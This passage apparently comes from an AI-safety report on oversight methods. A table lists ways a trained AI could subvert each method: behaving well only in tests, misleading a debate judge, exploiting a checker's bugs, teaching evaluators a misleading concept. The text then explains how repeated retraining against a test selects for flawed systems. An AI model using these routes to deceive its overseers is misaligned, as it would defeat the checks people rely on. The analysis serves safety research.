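| Foresight approval | Make a single step look more useful than it is | Approval that never depends on what the step led to | Only partly, because it has to shape training to remove the reward for long-term tricks |
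| Deference to a record | Behave well only in tests | Cases the system can't recognise as tests | Yes, although new situations may differ from the record |
| Deference to another AI | Exploit blind spots that both systems share | Different training data and methods | Yes, but separate judges can still share weaknesses |
| Certificate | Prove a weaker statement, or exploit a bug in the checker | A statement that people have read, and several checkers | Yes, but there is less need if the statement is right |
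| Consistency tests | Give answers that are wrong in a consistent way | Rules of logic, applied to new questions | Yes, and training on them would make them much less useful |
| Debate | Mislead the judge, as solver or as critic | An equally able opponent with the opposite reward | Yes, but critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave no clear benefit in the maths experiments |
| An evaluator who has learned the concept | Teach a misleading version of it | An examiner other than the system that taught it | Yes, if the evaluator's verdicts never become a reward |

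Training should corrupt certificates least, because a valid proof of the right statement is what developers want. Training rewards the system for finding such proofs, however strange, and leaves it little else to exploit. Training should corrupt immediate approval most, and MONA falls between the two because it prevented tricks that took several steps but not those within a single step.

A held-back test can lose its value even if no reward ever depends on it. If developers retrain a system each time it fails, and stop when it passes, they are selecting for systems that pass. Suppose a test catches a dangerous flaw 90% of the time, and each round of retraining leaves the flaw in place but changes how it shows. If the rounds are independent, the chance that a flawed version passes within ten attempts is

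1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Developers could avoid much of this by looking for the cause of a failure and using a new test once they think they have fixed it. But a new test with the same blind spot would help very little, and developers who lack the relevant concept may not know it is there.
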